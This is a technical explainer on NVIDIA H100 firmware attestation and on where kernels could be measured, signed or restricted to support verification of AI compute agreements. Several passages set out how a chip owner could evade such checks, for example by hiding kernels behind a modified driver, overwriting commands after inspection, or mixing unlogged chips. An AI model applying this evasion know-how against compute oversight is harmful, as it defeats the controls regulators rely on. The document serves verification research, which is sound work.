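# Measuring, signing and restricting the code that runs on AI accelerators after boot

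## What runs on an AI accelerator and what its boot measurement covers

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs the arithmetic of neural networks, many operations at a time. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. At power-on, an accelerator runs only a small body of code from its manufacturer. A host computer later sends it the programs that train or run a language model, and these may change from one hour to the next.

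NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100 (Hopper) generation, can produce cryptographic proof of which NVIDIA firmware they booted with, but no comparable proof of which programs they load afterwards. Engineers could narrow this gap by recording which programs a chip loads, allowing it to load only programs signed by some authority, or limiting what it can do regardless of the program. Cloud customers care about the gap because their code runs on other people's machines. AI governance researchers care because they want companies and states to be able to show others what they are doing with their chips.

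### From the model program down to the firmware

At the top sits the model program, usually Python code that describes a neural network and the steps for training or running it. It calls software libraries, and these supply GPU kernels. A GPU kernel, or simply a kernel, is a compiled program that runs on the accelerator's compute units. One kernel multiplies two matrices, another rescales a row of numbers, and a training run launches such kernels over and over. (The core of an operating system is also a "kernel"; the full phrase "operating-system kernel" avoids the confusion.)

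The libraries reach the chip through the driver, host software that turns a program's requests into accelerator commands. The user-mode part of NVIDIA's driver belongs to CUDA, the company's platform for GPU programming, and runs inside the user's process. The operating-system part runs with kernel privileges. Besides its compute units, the GPU contains several small control processors that start the chip, manage its memory and handle encryption. These processors run firmware, low-level code that NVIDIA signs.

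| Layer | Where it runs | Who writes it | In the H100's boot measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model program | Host processor | The user | No |
| Libraries and CUDA runtime | Host processor | NVIDIA and others | No |
| Driver, user-mode part | Host processor | NVIDIA | No |
| Driver, operating-system part | Host processor | NVIDIA | No |
| GPU kernels | GPU compute units | Anyone | No |
| Firmware | GPU control processors | NVIDIA | Yes |

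Much of what the public knows about the lower layers comes from outside NVIDIA. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) instrumented the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted its exchanges with an H100, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The firmware and the user-mode driver are closed, so some of their account is inference, which they mark as such.

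### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The H100's start-up uses one called SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated output, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same output. The hash can therefore represent the file, but only someone who already has a copy of the file, or a list matching hashes to names, can use the hash to identify it.

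A signer computes a digital signature from a file's hash and a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes, but not what the bytes do when they run.

In secure boot, each start-up stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. Measurement instead stores a hash of each stage before it runs, and start-up continues whatever the hash is. Measurement can reveal problems that secure boot misses. For example, an old firmware version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature and so pass secure boot, but anyone who checks the stored hash can identify the version.

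A device has to protect its stored measurements from later tampering. It usually does this with a register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. When a new measurement *m* arrives, the hardware replaces the register's current value *r* with H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the two joined together. Software that runs later can add measurements, but it cannot erase one or restore an earlier value without a reset. The H100 has registers of this type.

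Attestation sends the measurements to another party. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An *attester* (the device) produces *evidence* (signed measurements). A *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the hashes expected from a good device, and passes its result to a *relying party*, which decides how to act on it.

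Birkholz and colleagues also describe layered attestation, in which each layer of software measures the next before starting it. In their example, read-only memory measures a bootloader, which then measures an operating-system kernel. They add that the operating-system kernel could measure an application, which would give the verifier a third set of claims. On an H100, the chain of measurements ends at the firmware, whose published role does not include measuring the GPU kernels that run after it.

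### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA says it introduced encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection with its Turing and Ampere chips, and attested boot with Hopper. An NVIDIA engineer described the H100's boot order in a 2024 forum thread (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*). An external root of trust starts first, if the board has one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and then a security processor called SEC2. The last three are on the H100 chip itself.

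A root of trust is the component at the bottom of the chain, whose correctness everyone has to assume. The external root of trust is a separate security chip on the circuit board that controls the flash memory holding the board's firmware. It checks and loads the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own boot ROM, which contains code that nobody can change after manufacture, checks the same firmware again.

The FSP completes its start-up without help from the host. From there on the host's driver takes part, in a sequence that Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* both describe:

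1. The driver waits until the FSP is ready. It then takes two firmware images from its own package and puts them in ordinary host memory. One is a small loader. The other is the resource manager, the firmware that will run the GPU's control plane.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's memory address, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies the signature and, if it is valid, starts the loader.
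4. The loader sets aside GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it, and checks that it is authentic and intact.
5. The loader directs the GSP to the resource manager's first instruction, and the GSP is running.

The signature check proves nothing unless the FSP can also recognise the key as NVIDIA's, because the key arrives in the same message as the signature. The Linux documentation leaves this step implicit.

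It is less clear when SEC2 starts. According to the forum answer, it starts after the GSP, but the handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. They also found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The Linux documentation describes no role for SEC2 in starting the GSP on either generation. The disagreement matters little for judging the boot measurement, since NVIDIA signs the firmware that all of these processors run.

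The resource manager and a kernel take mostly the same route to the GPU. Both sit in host memory, which the machine's owner can read and alter, and then cross the bus. The chip checks the resource manager's signature on arrival, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with it, and NVIDIA could leave its delivery to an untrusted host. Kernels, however, need no signature from NVIDIA or anyone else at any step of the process described in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which states the company's goal of letting users' existing kernels run without changes.

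### The attestation report

GPU attestation was introduced as part of confidential computing. A customer rents a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's owner, and attaches a GPU to it. Before sending data to the GPU, the customer wants proof that it is a real NVIDIA product with unmodified firmware. A verifier, which may run inside the virtual machine or on a remote server, sends the GPU a request containing a fresh random number. The GPU includes that number in its signed reply so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

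The verifier first has to establish who signed the report. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses. The GPU signs its reports with a second key pair, the attestation key. It derives this pair at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware yields a different attestation key.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

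- The Attestation Certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The Device Identity Key signs it.
- The Device Identity Certificate identifies the individual GPU. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
- The Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates lead from there up to NVIDIA's root authority.

The GPU supplies the Attestation and Device Identity Certificates, and the driver supplies the other certificates in the chain. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with a local copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. The verifier also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

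Sources differ on which control processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues, working from patents, say it is SEC2, while the NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread says it is an isolated partition of the GSP.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each gives the measurement's type and size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that the GPU keeps in flash memory. The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch two files of reference values, called reference integrity manifests, from an NVIDIA server. One is for the driver and the other is for the VBIOS. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signatures on the manifests, then compares the hash in each record with the values they allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

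If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, which lets CUDA programs start. This step controls when kernels may run on the GPU but does not restrict which kernels may run.

NVIDIA lists six kinds of thing that the measurements cover: fixed hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware after initialisation, "runtime" states and configurations, microcode that comes with the driver, and a block of signed proprietary data. The runtime entry is very unlikely to include users' programs, because NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds a driver or a VBIOS, before most users have written the kernels they will run. If loading a kernel changed any record that the verifier compares with the manifests, the next attestation would fail for nearly every customer, because NVIDIA would not have seen their code in advance.

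NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documentation lists everything that a verifier returns for a GPU, and none of it describes a workload. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each device, which cover the state of the certificates, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether the random number matches, whether secure boot is on and debugging is off, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. Some uncertainty remains about records that have no reference value, because NVIDIA's manifests label the records only with generic names such as "Measurement_1", and an outsider cannot match each one to a component.

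### What the "driver" reference values refer to

The GPU does not measure the driver on the host and would not expose a modified one, although the phrase "driver manifest" suggests otherwise. A developer who believed roughly what the phrase suggests described a test case in another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The developer had altered the operating-system part of the driver for an unrelated experiment, compiled it and loaded it, and the attestation check still passed.

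According to the reply in the thread, the GPU's control processors get firmware from the flash memory on the board and from the driver, which carries firmware files and loads them onto the GPU. The GPU measures the firmware from both sources, along with its own fuses. The "driver" reference values are the expected hashes of the firmware that the driver delivers. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver program on the host.

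The published names of the manifests fit this explanation. The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* page gives the example "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05", in which GH100 is the chip inside the H100 and 535.104.05 is a driver release. The release number identifies the driver package, and the hashes in the manifest cover the part of that package that ends up on the chip.

This omission is serious for anyone who hopes to learn about kernels from the host's software, because the driver handles every kernel on its way to the GPU. A modified driver could substitute one kernel for another, or leave one out of a log, and the GPU's attestation would still pass. Evidence about the driver has to come from attestation of the virtual machine it runs in.

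### Two workloads with one set of measurements

Suppose a research institute owns a server with one H100 GPU, which uses driver version 550.90.07 and VBIOS version 96.00.9F.00.01. On Monday the institute runs a weather simulation. The kernels divide the atmosphere into a grid and update the temperature, pressure and wind at each point from the values at neighbouring points. On Tuesday the institute resets the GPU and trains a language model. The kernels now multiply large matrices, compute the error in the model's predictions, and adjust its weights.

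A verifier requests a report on each day. On both days, the FSP started from the same firmware, the same loader passed the same check, and the same resource manager took over with the same settings. The GPU derives the same attestation key because the fused secret and the firmware measurements are unchanged. The hashes in all 64 records can match. The verifier fetches the same two manifests and reports success. The signed reports differ because each contains its own random number, but this difference carries no information about the weather or the language model.

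The records would change if the institute changed the machine itself, by installing a new driver with different firmware or putting the GPU into its debugging mode. But if it skipped the reset, attested on Monday morning, ran the simulation until lunch and trained the model all afternoon, a second report that evening could still match the first.

NVIDIA's design suits the customer of a confidential virtual machine, who supplied the kernels and does not need the GPU to identify them. The measurements show whether the underlying machine is sound, which is what the customer needs to know.

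### What has to stay true after start-up

Attestation describes a device at particular moments, but people use it to draw conclusions about the time in between. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) described this problem for ordinary computers. Attestation then covered only a machine's initial state, so its value depended on nobody overwriting that state later. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this was hard to ensure with the operating systems of the day, because attackers could manipulate them through security bugs.

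Every scheme for recording or restricting kernels assumes that, after boot, the accelerator's firmware stays as the chip measured it and the protection around its memory holds. There are fair grounds for this assumption on the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks the host from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of the GPU's registers do.

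The assumption is weakest when the chip's owner has the laboratory equipment to attack it physically. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. This exclusion is acceptable to a cloud customer, since a cloud company has little reason to dismantle its own hardware to spy on a tenant, but a government that wants to hide a training run might consider such an attack worth the effort. The threat model also treats the virtual machine as trusted, and in a governance setting the virtual machine belongs to the party under inspection.

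### Four claims about code

People mean quite different things when they call code "verified" or "attested". They confuse four claims in particular, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

*The code is unaltered.* This claim means that the code that arrived matches the code that was sent. In confidential mode, the H100 already protects kernels in this sense. Data crosses the bus encrypted and with an authentication tag, and decryption fails if someone changes the data on the way. This protects the code's owner against outsiders, but the owner can still send any code, so outsiders get no assurance about the owner.

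*The code is known.* The hash matches a list entry that means something to the verifier, for instance "NVIDIA's resource manager, release 550.90.07". The H100's attestation supports this claim for firmware, because one company writes all the firmware and publishes the reference values. Kernels have many authors, and nobody publishes a complete list. Sadeghi and Stüble argued that even for operating systems, a verifier who cannot assess every version will accept a few mainstream ones and shut out alternative software. An update also changes the hash, even if it changes nothing the verifier cares about.

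*The code has a certain property.* For example, a program only runs a finished model and does not train one. This is usually what the verifier wants to know. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore proposed that a trusted third party examine a configuration and certify that it provides some property. The device would then attest to the property without revealing the configuration. They conceded that determining such properties is in practice "difficult, if not impossible". Accelerators add a complication, because the property may not belong to any single kernel. The same matrix multiplication kernel can be used in training and in answering users' questions. The two uses differ in the order in which kernels run and what happens to the results.

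Even if a record of approved kernels is accurate, the chip may also have run code that was never recorded. To rule that out, either the record must be complete or the chip must reject unapproved code. Secure boot rejects unapproved firmware, but nothing on the H100 rejects unapproved kernels.

Either claim can be true without the other. A chip might load only kernels from an approved list that nobody has analysed, so other code cannot run but the properties of the approved code remain unknown. Or an inspector might prove that one program on a server only answers questions, but another program on the same server could be training a model.

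### Why governance researchers want more than known firmware

Rules about AI concern what people do with chips, so enforcing them depends on the claims about properties and about excluding other code. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of mechanisms for international AI agreements, considers rules that set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Under such a rule, parties must verify *all* the computing power above the threshold, so showing that some chips did something harmless is not enough.

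*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides what a verifier might want to know about a workload into three categories. Compute accounting measures how much calculation went into a training run, for comparison with legal reporting thresholds such as the 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Workload classification distinguishes AI from other computing, and one stage of a model's life from another. Detailed workload verification checks more specific facts, such as whether the training data included material on weapons or whether the developer carried out certain safety tests. Compute accounting may need only a trustworthy meter, while the other two require claims about the workload's properties.

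Other proposals would have the chip enforce rules as well as report on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes workload approval, in which a verifier examines each workload beforehand and chips work only when they receive a valid signature. It rates the feasibility as medium, with two to five years of development, and warns that the verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. It also describes firmware and software restrictions, such as a ban on training across more than 16 GPUs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enforcing rules with new hardware, a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules.

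*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches one way to build on existing attestation. Secure boot would guarantee that particular system software is present, and this software would require the operator to declare each workload as training or inference and to state where in memory the model's weights and data are. The paper also warns that an operator could get around this scheme by mixing compliant chips with others that lack the software and so log nothing, or by using a malicious host processor to send a compliant chip instructions that never reach the log.

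Scale is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges confidential computing better suited to bounded tasks on a single GPU than to attesting whole training runs. It assumes that the technology does not extend beyond one GPU, which is out of date. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe modes in which one confidential virtual machine uses eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, though only Blackwell encrypts the links between them. But a frontier training run still spans hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and a verifier would have to combine evidence from all the machines and establish that none was missing.

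## Tracing how code reaches an NVIDIA GPU and choosing where to check it

Any scheme for recording or restricting kernels has to intercept them somewhere between the programmer's source code and the GPU's compute units. Along the way, a kernel changes form several times and passes through software that different people control. Where the check is placed therefore determines which form of the kernel it can inspect and who could remove the check.

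Vector addition is about the simplest kernel there is. It adds two lists of a million numbers, *a* and *b*, and writes the sums into a third list, *c*. The source code describes the work of a single thread:

- Compute *i* = block number × 256 + thread number.
- If *i* is less than 1,000,000, set *c*[*i*] = *a*[*i*] + *b*[*i*].

The GPU runs many copies of this code at once, in blocks of 256 threads. Covering the lists takes 3,907 blocks, and the "if" stops the 192 surplus threads from writing past the end.

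### From source code to GPU memory

NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, splits a program into a part for the host processor and a part for the GPU. It translates the GPU part into PTX, an intermediate code that is not tied to one GPU generation. Another NVIDIA tool, which is closed-source, turns the PTX into a GPU binary, or "cubin", which contains machine code for a particular generation. The compiler then packs one or more GPU binaries, usually along with the PTX, into an ordinary executable file.

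When the program runs, the user-mode part of NVIDIA's driver looks in this package for a GPU binary that suits the chip. If it finds none, it compiles the PTX on the host processor while the program waits, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. Frameworks such as PyTorch also use JIT compilation to produce new kernels specialised to the current data shapes during a run, so unfamiliar code can appear hours after the program started.

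JIT compilation makes it harder to decide which file a check should examine. An H100 can run a vector-addition program compiled before the H100 existed, because the driver can produce machine code from the program's PTX. A hash of the executable then identifies what the author distributed, but identifying what the compute units will run requires a hash of the bytes in GPU memory. A driver update can change the hash of those bytes without changing the executable's hash.

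*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes the next step, in which the software sets aside GPU memory for each kernel's code, constants and per-thread local storage. The software then has the GPU copy the code and constants from host memory by direct memory access (DMA). Dedicated hardware, called a copy engine in NVIDIA GPUs, moves the data without the host processor handling each byte. By default, recent CUDA releases load a kernel only when the program first uses it.

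### How a launch reaches the GPU

The machine code is now in GPU memory, but it does nothing until the program launches it. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, worked out the launch path from the open-source part of the driver and captured the commands on an A40, a data-centre GPU of the Ampere generation. They write that the procedure is the same across generations. For vector addition, it goes as follows:

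1. The program calls a launch function and gives it the kernel, the number of blocks and threads, and the addresses of *a*, *b* and *c*.
2. The user-mode driver packs the settings into a launch descriptor. According to Gu and colleagues, this contains the block and thread counts, the registers and memory that the kernel needs, and pointers to its code and arguments.
3. The driver writes commands into a *command buffer* (NVIDIA's "pushbuffer"), a stretch of memory that holds a stream of 4-byte entries.
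4. It adds an entry to a queue (the "GPFIFO"). The entry is 8 bytes long and gives the address and length of the new commands. The driver also moves an index forward to mark the entry as new.
5. It writes a channel number to a GPU register called the *doorbell*. A channel is a command queue with its own address space and execution state, and the write signals that this channel has work waiting.
6. The GPU's front end fetches the queue entry, reads the commands at the address in it, and passes them to the compute engine. The compute engine finds the kernel's instructions through the pointer in the descriptor and starts the threads.

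The launch commands identify the kernel only by the memory address of its code. They contain no hash or signature, so checking the code at this stage also requires finding out which bytes are at that address.

None of these steps requires the program to enter the operating-system kernel. The operating-system part of the driver maps the doorbell into the process's address space beforehand, and the user-mode driver can then ring it with an ordinary memory write. This avoids a switch into the operating-system kernel at every launch, but it also bypasses the layer where an administrator would normally enforce a rule.

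Yan and colleagues put the operating-system driver back into the path. They modified it to give any process that requests the doorbell a page of ordinary memory instead, and they set a hardware watchpoint on that page. A watchpoint is a processor feature that debuggers use to stop a program when it accesses a chosen address. When the user-mode driver writes to the page, the processor pauses the program and enters the operating-system kernel. The modified driver then looks up the channel, follows its records to the new commands, copies them into a log and forwards the write to the real doorbell.

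This method captured the commands of NVIDIA's own driver, which does not try to evade it. A hostile program would be harder to check. On the A40 machine, the command buffer was in host memory, and the GPU fetched the commands only after the doorbell write. A program could present harmless commands for inspection, then overwrite them before the GPU read them. To prevent this, the checking software would have to copy the commands into memory that the program cannot write to and give the GPU the address of the copy.

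There is some precedent for regularly intercepting commands at this level. *Efficient Performance-Aware GPU Sharing with Compatibility and Isolation through Kernel Space Interception* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes KRYPTON, which intercepts command buffers in the operating-system kernel so that several applications can share a GPU. It works in the kernel because earlier schemes, which worked in user space, supported only CUDA programs and let one application's crash disrupt the others. KRYPTON needed 32.1% fewer GPUs than the systems it was compared with. Its purpose is efficient sharing, so this result does not show that the interception would withstand a user trying to bypass it.

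A single doorbell write can also start many kernels. A program can describe a sequence of launches as a *CUDA graph*, upload it once and then start the whole sequence with one call. Yan and colleagues tested graphs of up to 2,000 identical short kernels. With CUDA 11.8, launching the longest graph took 45,476 bytes of commands and several doorbell writes. With CUDA 13.0, it took one doorbell write and 2,216 bytes, or about one byte per kernel, which is too little to give each kernel's address. To list the kernels in such a graph, software would have to inspect the earlier upload as well as the commands sent at launch, and NVIDIA does not publicly document what many of these commands mean.

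### What confidential mode changes

In confidential mode, the operating-system driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's system processor (GSP) at start-up. Both sides use this secret to derive the session keys that protect traffic on the bus. Gu and colleagues counted 44 session keys on an H100: six for messages to and from the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines. The user-mode driver gets the keys it needs from the operating-system driver.

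Gu and colleagues saw the user-mode driver request keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines. From this they inferred how CUDA programs use the keys, and they call the result "reasoned speculation". On their account, the machine code for vector addition would travel in four steps:

1. The user-mode driver encrypts the code with a copy-engine key.
2. It puts the encrypted code in a staging buffer, a piece of unprotected memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach.
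3. A copy engine fetches the code, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.
4. The engine writes the decrypted code to the GPU's protected memory, which the host cannot read or write.

The launch descriptor and the kernel's arguments probably take a similar route through SEC2. NVIDIA's open-source memory-management driver provides better evidence about the commands themselves. At start-up, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands, which SEC2 verifies before running them. These commands set up channels whose queues are in protected memory. Later commands arrive encrypted, and a command already waiting in the channel decrypts them into protected memory and starts them.

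"Signed" has a narrower meaning here than for firmware. NVIDIA signs firmware with a private key that nobody else has. The driver signs commands by computing an authentication tag (an HMAC) with a secret key that the virtual machine and the GPU share. Either could compute the tag, so a stored command with a valid tag would not prove to an outsider that the GPU had ever received it.

A valid tag also doesn't show that anyone approved the code. The virtual machine receives its session keys before it loads its first kernel, and it can use them to encrypt any code. If the user replaced vector addition with a kernel for training a banned model, the driver would encrypt the new kernel with the same key and the GPU would accept it. The tag only ties the code to the virtual machine that set up the session. It may not identify the program inside the virtual machine, because all channels that use the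 same copy-engine unit at the same privilege level share a key. Proving approval would require a key that the virtual machine's user does not hold.

Encryption also limits where the code can be checked. A device on the bus, or the software that manages virtual machines on the host, has access only to the encrypted code, so the check has to happen inside the virtual machine before encryption or inside the GPU after decryption.

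Launches already take longer in confidential-computing mode. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) compares performance with the mode on and off, using an H100 with Intel processors. The time the host spent on a launch grew by a factor of 1.42 on average, and by 5.31 in the worst case, a program with only ten launches. Kernel running time rose by just 0.48% when programs copied their data explicitly instead of relying on automatic page migration between host and GPU.

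Yang and colleagues also profiled a single launch and found calls into the operating-system driver, both with and without confidential mode. This seems to conflict with the launch path that Yan and colleagues describe. The most likely explanation is that the profile includes one-off preparation. In confidential mode, for example, the calls allocated a buffer and converted private memory into shared memory. In a separate test, the first launch of a kernel took much longer than later ones.

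### Graviton and the command processor

Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos and colleagues, is a research forerunner of NVIDIA's confidential mode. It is meant to protect a cloud customer's code and data from the machine's owner. The design changes the *command processor*, the front-end unit that fetches commands and passes them to the GPU's engines, but leaves the compute cores and memory controller as they are.

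In Graviton, a customer's software asks the command processor for a secure channel and supplies a public key. The command processor creates a secret channel key, encrypts it with the public key and returns it in a signed report about the GPU. It then decrypts and authenticates every group of commands on the channel, and a counter prevents an attacker from dropping, repeating or reordering them.

Graviton also takes control of GPU memory away from the driver. On an ordinary GPU, the driver edits the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations, so a malicious driver could give one customer access to another's memory. Under Graviton, the driver must send each change to the command processor, which keeps a hidden record of who owns every 4-kilobyte page. The command processor blocks any change that would map one customer's page into another's address space, and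 it clears pages before anyone reuses them.

One new command, CH_MEASURE, comes close to what a kernel-recording scheme needs. The command processor hashes a chosen range of GPU memory and returns the hash with an authentication tag. The customer's software uses this command when it loads its first kernel, which decrypts everything that follows. The software copies that kernel to the GPU unencrypted, requests a measurement, and compares the returned hash with one it computed itself.

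An outside verifier could not rely on this measurement, because the customer chooses which memory to measure and can leave out a kernel. The customer also holds the channel key and so could forge the tag. For a verifier to rely on the measurement, the command processor would have to measure all code automatically and sign the results with the GPU's attestation key. Graviton already gives the GPU such a key, but uses it only for the report at the start of a session.

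Volos and colleagues evaluated Graviton by emulation because they could not reprogram the command processors of their NVIDIA GPUs. Their software translated each new command into a series of existing ones that interrupted the host. A program on the host then reconstructed the new command and carried it out. The experiment showed that CUDA applications could work with the new interface and gave rough timings, but it could not establish whether a real command processor would enforce the rules correctly.

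In the emulation, each secure launch took 9.2 microseconds (µs), including 0.8 µs to encrypt the commands and 3 µs to decrypt them. Volos and colleagues estimated that a hardware encryption engine would cut the decryption time to about 30 nanoseconds. They estimated that whole applications would then slow down by 17% to 33%, mostly from encrypting and decrypting commands and data. The time to load a set of kernels rose from 1.72 to 85.27 milliseconds, but programs load kernels far less often than they launch them.

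### Checking once at load or at every launch

A system can check a kernel once at load, before its first run, or every time it launches. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of check in one system, built for an AMD graphics card. When a program loads a kernel, Honeycomb analyses the machine code to prove that the kernel can access only permitted memory. At each launch, a security monitor confirms that the kernel has passed this analysis and that its arguments satisfy the conditions the analysis assumed.

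For a program that trained a small language model, the load-time analysis took 162 milliseconds for all 73 kernels. The launch-time check took about 8 microseconds per launch, so after about 20,000 launches the checks would have taken longer in total than the analysis. A load-time check that only compared hashes should be faster than the analysis, because computing a hash is much less work than analysing every memory access.

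Whether 8 µs matters depends on how long the kernels run. *Hummingbird* (2026) reports that kernels take between 5 µs and 7.49 ms when an NVIDIA A100 runs the language model Llama-8B. An 8 µs check would take longer than the shortest kernel but only about a thousandth as long as the longest. The host can also prepare the next launch while the GPU is still busy, which hides some or all of the delay. Yang and colleagues found that this overlap hid the slower launches of confidential mode in programs with long kernels, but programs with many short kernels slowed down. Honeycomb as a whole slowed one language model by 2% and had no measurable effect on another, because long matrix multiplications took up most of the time.

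A verifier that checks code at load can learn which kernels a program could run, which is enough for an allowlist. Checking at launch also reveals how often each kernel runs, in what order and on how much data. Telling training from inference is likely to require some of this additional information.

The main weakness of a load-time check is that it approves only the bytes in memory at one moment. After the GPU accepts the vector-addition kernel, the user can copy different machine code to the same address and repeat the same launch commands, and the GPU will run the new code. Alternatively, the user can leave the approved kernel alone, store new machine code in a buffer that supposedly contains data, and write a launch descriptor that points to that buffer.

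A load-time check therefore needs four protections for memory:

- **The check must examine the copy that will run.** The system should first move the code to protected memory and then hash it there. Otherwise the user could swap the code between the hash and the move.
- **Nobody may change the code afterwards.** This has to cover the host, the copy engines, other kernels and changes to the page tables. It also has to cover data inside the command buffer. Yan and colleagues found that the driver sends transfers smaller than 24 kilobytes that way, and the compute engine then writes them to memory without using a copy engine. The machine code for vector addition would easily fit.
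- **The compute units may fetch instructions only from approved pages.** Without this rule, a launch or a jump inside a kernel could lead to unapproved code in a data buffer.
- **Approval must end when the memory is freed.** The next program to use the same pages should not inherit it.

Graviton provides only part of this. Its ownership rules keep other customers and the driver out of a customer's memory, but the customer can still overwrite code after measuring it. That is a serious gap when the customer is the party being inspected.

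Honeycomb goes further by keeping approved code in a region that the application's kernels cannot write to and rejecting kernels that modify themselves or jump to an address computed at run time. It still relies on its launch-time check to ensure that each launch refers to an approved kernel. A GPU that enforced the rule about approved pages in hardware could skip that check, and the load-time check would then add no delay to launches.

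### Five places for a check

The table compares five places along the route to check the code. The delays are for a check at every launch unless the entry says otherwise. Delays without a named source are rough estimates.

| Place | What it can see | Who could replace it | What must be redesigned | Likely delay per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework loader | Source code or PTX, kernel names and the model program, but only for kernels from that framework | Anyone who can edit the program | The loader of each framework | Under 1 µs |
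| User-mode driver | PTX, final machine code, arguments and launches of every program that uses CUDA normally | The user of the process | NVIDIA's closed driver library | Under 1 µs |
| Operating-system driver | Memory mappings and channels now; code and commands if loading and launching went through it | The administrator of the virtual machine, though attestation can reveal the change | The direct path from the process to the doorbell, and control of code memory | About 8 µs, going by the similar check of Mai and colleagues |
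| GPU firmware | Requests for memory and channels, and some signed commands; final machine code if it handled loading | NVIDIA, or someone with its signing key | Firmware, and possibly hardware, so that no code can enter GPU memory by another route | None for a check at load; probably several µs at launch |
| GPU hardware | At command fetch, launch settings and code addresses; at instruction fetch, the instructions that run | Nobody after manufacture, short of a physical attack | The chip | About 30 ns to decrypt commands, as Volos and colleagues estimate; none for a page rule |

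A framework loader is the easiest place to add a check. The loader could, for example, require a signature on each kernel from Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python. This could help a company protect its own staff from tampered code, but it would not stop a user who wants to avoid the check, because that user can call the driver directly. Covering every framework would also take work. Mai and colleagues found patching frameworks such as PyTorch a bigger practical challenge than preparing the kernels, and eventually made the change in the user-space runtime underneath.

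The user-mode driver has the most information, because it handles the PTX, the machine code and the launch settings together. But it runs inside the process it would have to check. Yan and colleagues found where a process kept its command buffer and queue, wrote their own copy commands there and rang the doorbell without calling CUDA. A user who did the same with launch commands would bypass any check in the user-mode driver.

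Moving the check to the operating-system driver closes this route only if user programs lose direct access to the doorbell and to the memory that holds code. The administrator could still install a different driver, so a verifier would also need attestation of the virtual machine. Honeycomb's arrangement on AMD processors is more robust. Its monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the virtual machine's operating system and is the only software with access to the command queues. Attestation covers the monitor, so the verifier does not have to trust the operating system or the GPU driver.

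Both arrangements rely on the host processor to protect the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues cite many published attacks on the AMD and Intel technologies that provide this protection. A cloud customer can expect the provider to install fixes, but a verifier inspecting a hostile owner can be less confident, because the owner controls the machine and could leave a known flaw unpatched.

Checks inside the GPU avoid this dependence. NVIDIA's signature already protects the firmware, and firmware updates come with the driver package, so a firmware check might reach chips that customers already own. It might miss some code, however, because the copy engines can place code in GPU memory on instructions from the user-mode driver, and outsiders do not know whether firmware on existing chips could force every load through a control processor. The control processors are also small compared with the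 compute units they serve, so checking each kernel once would suit them better than taking part in every launch.

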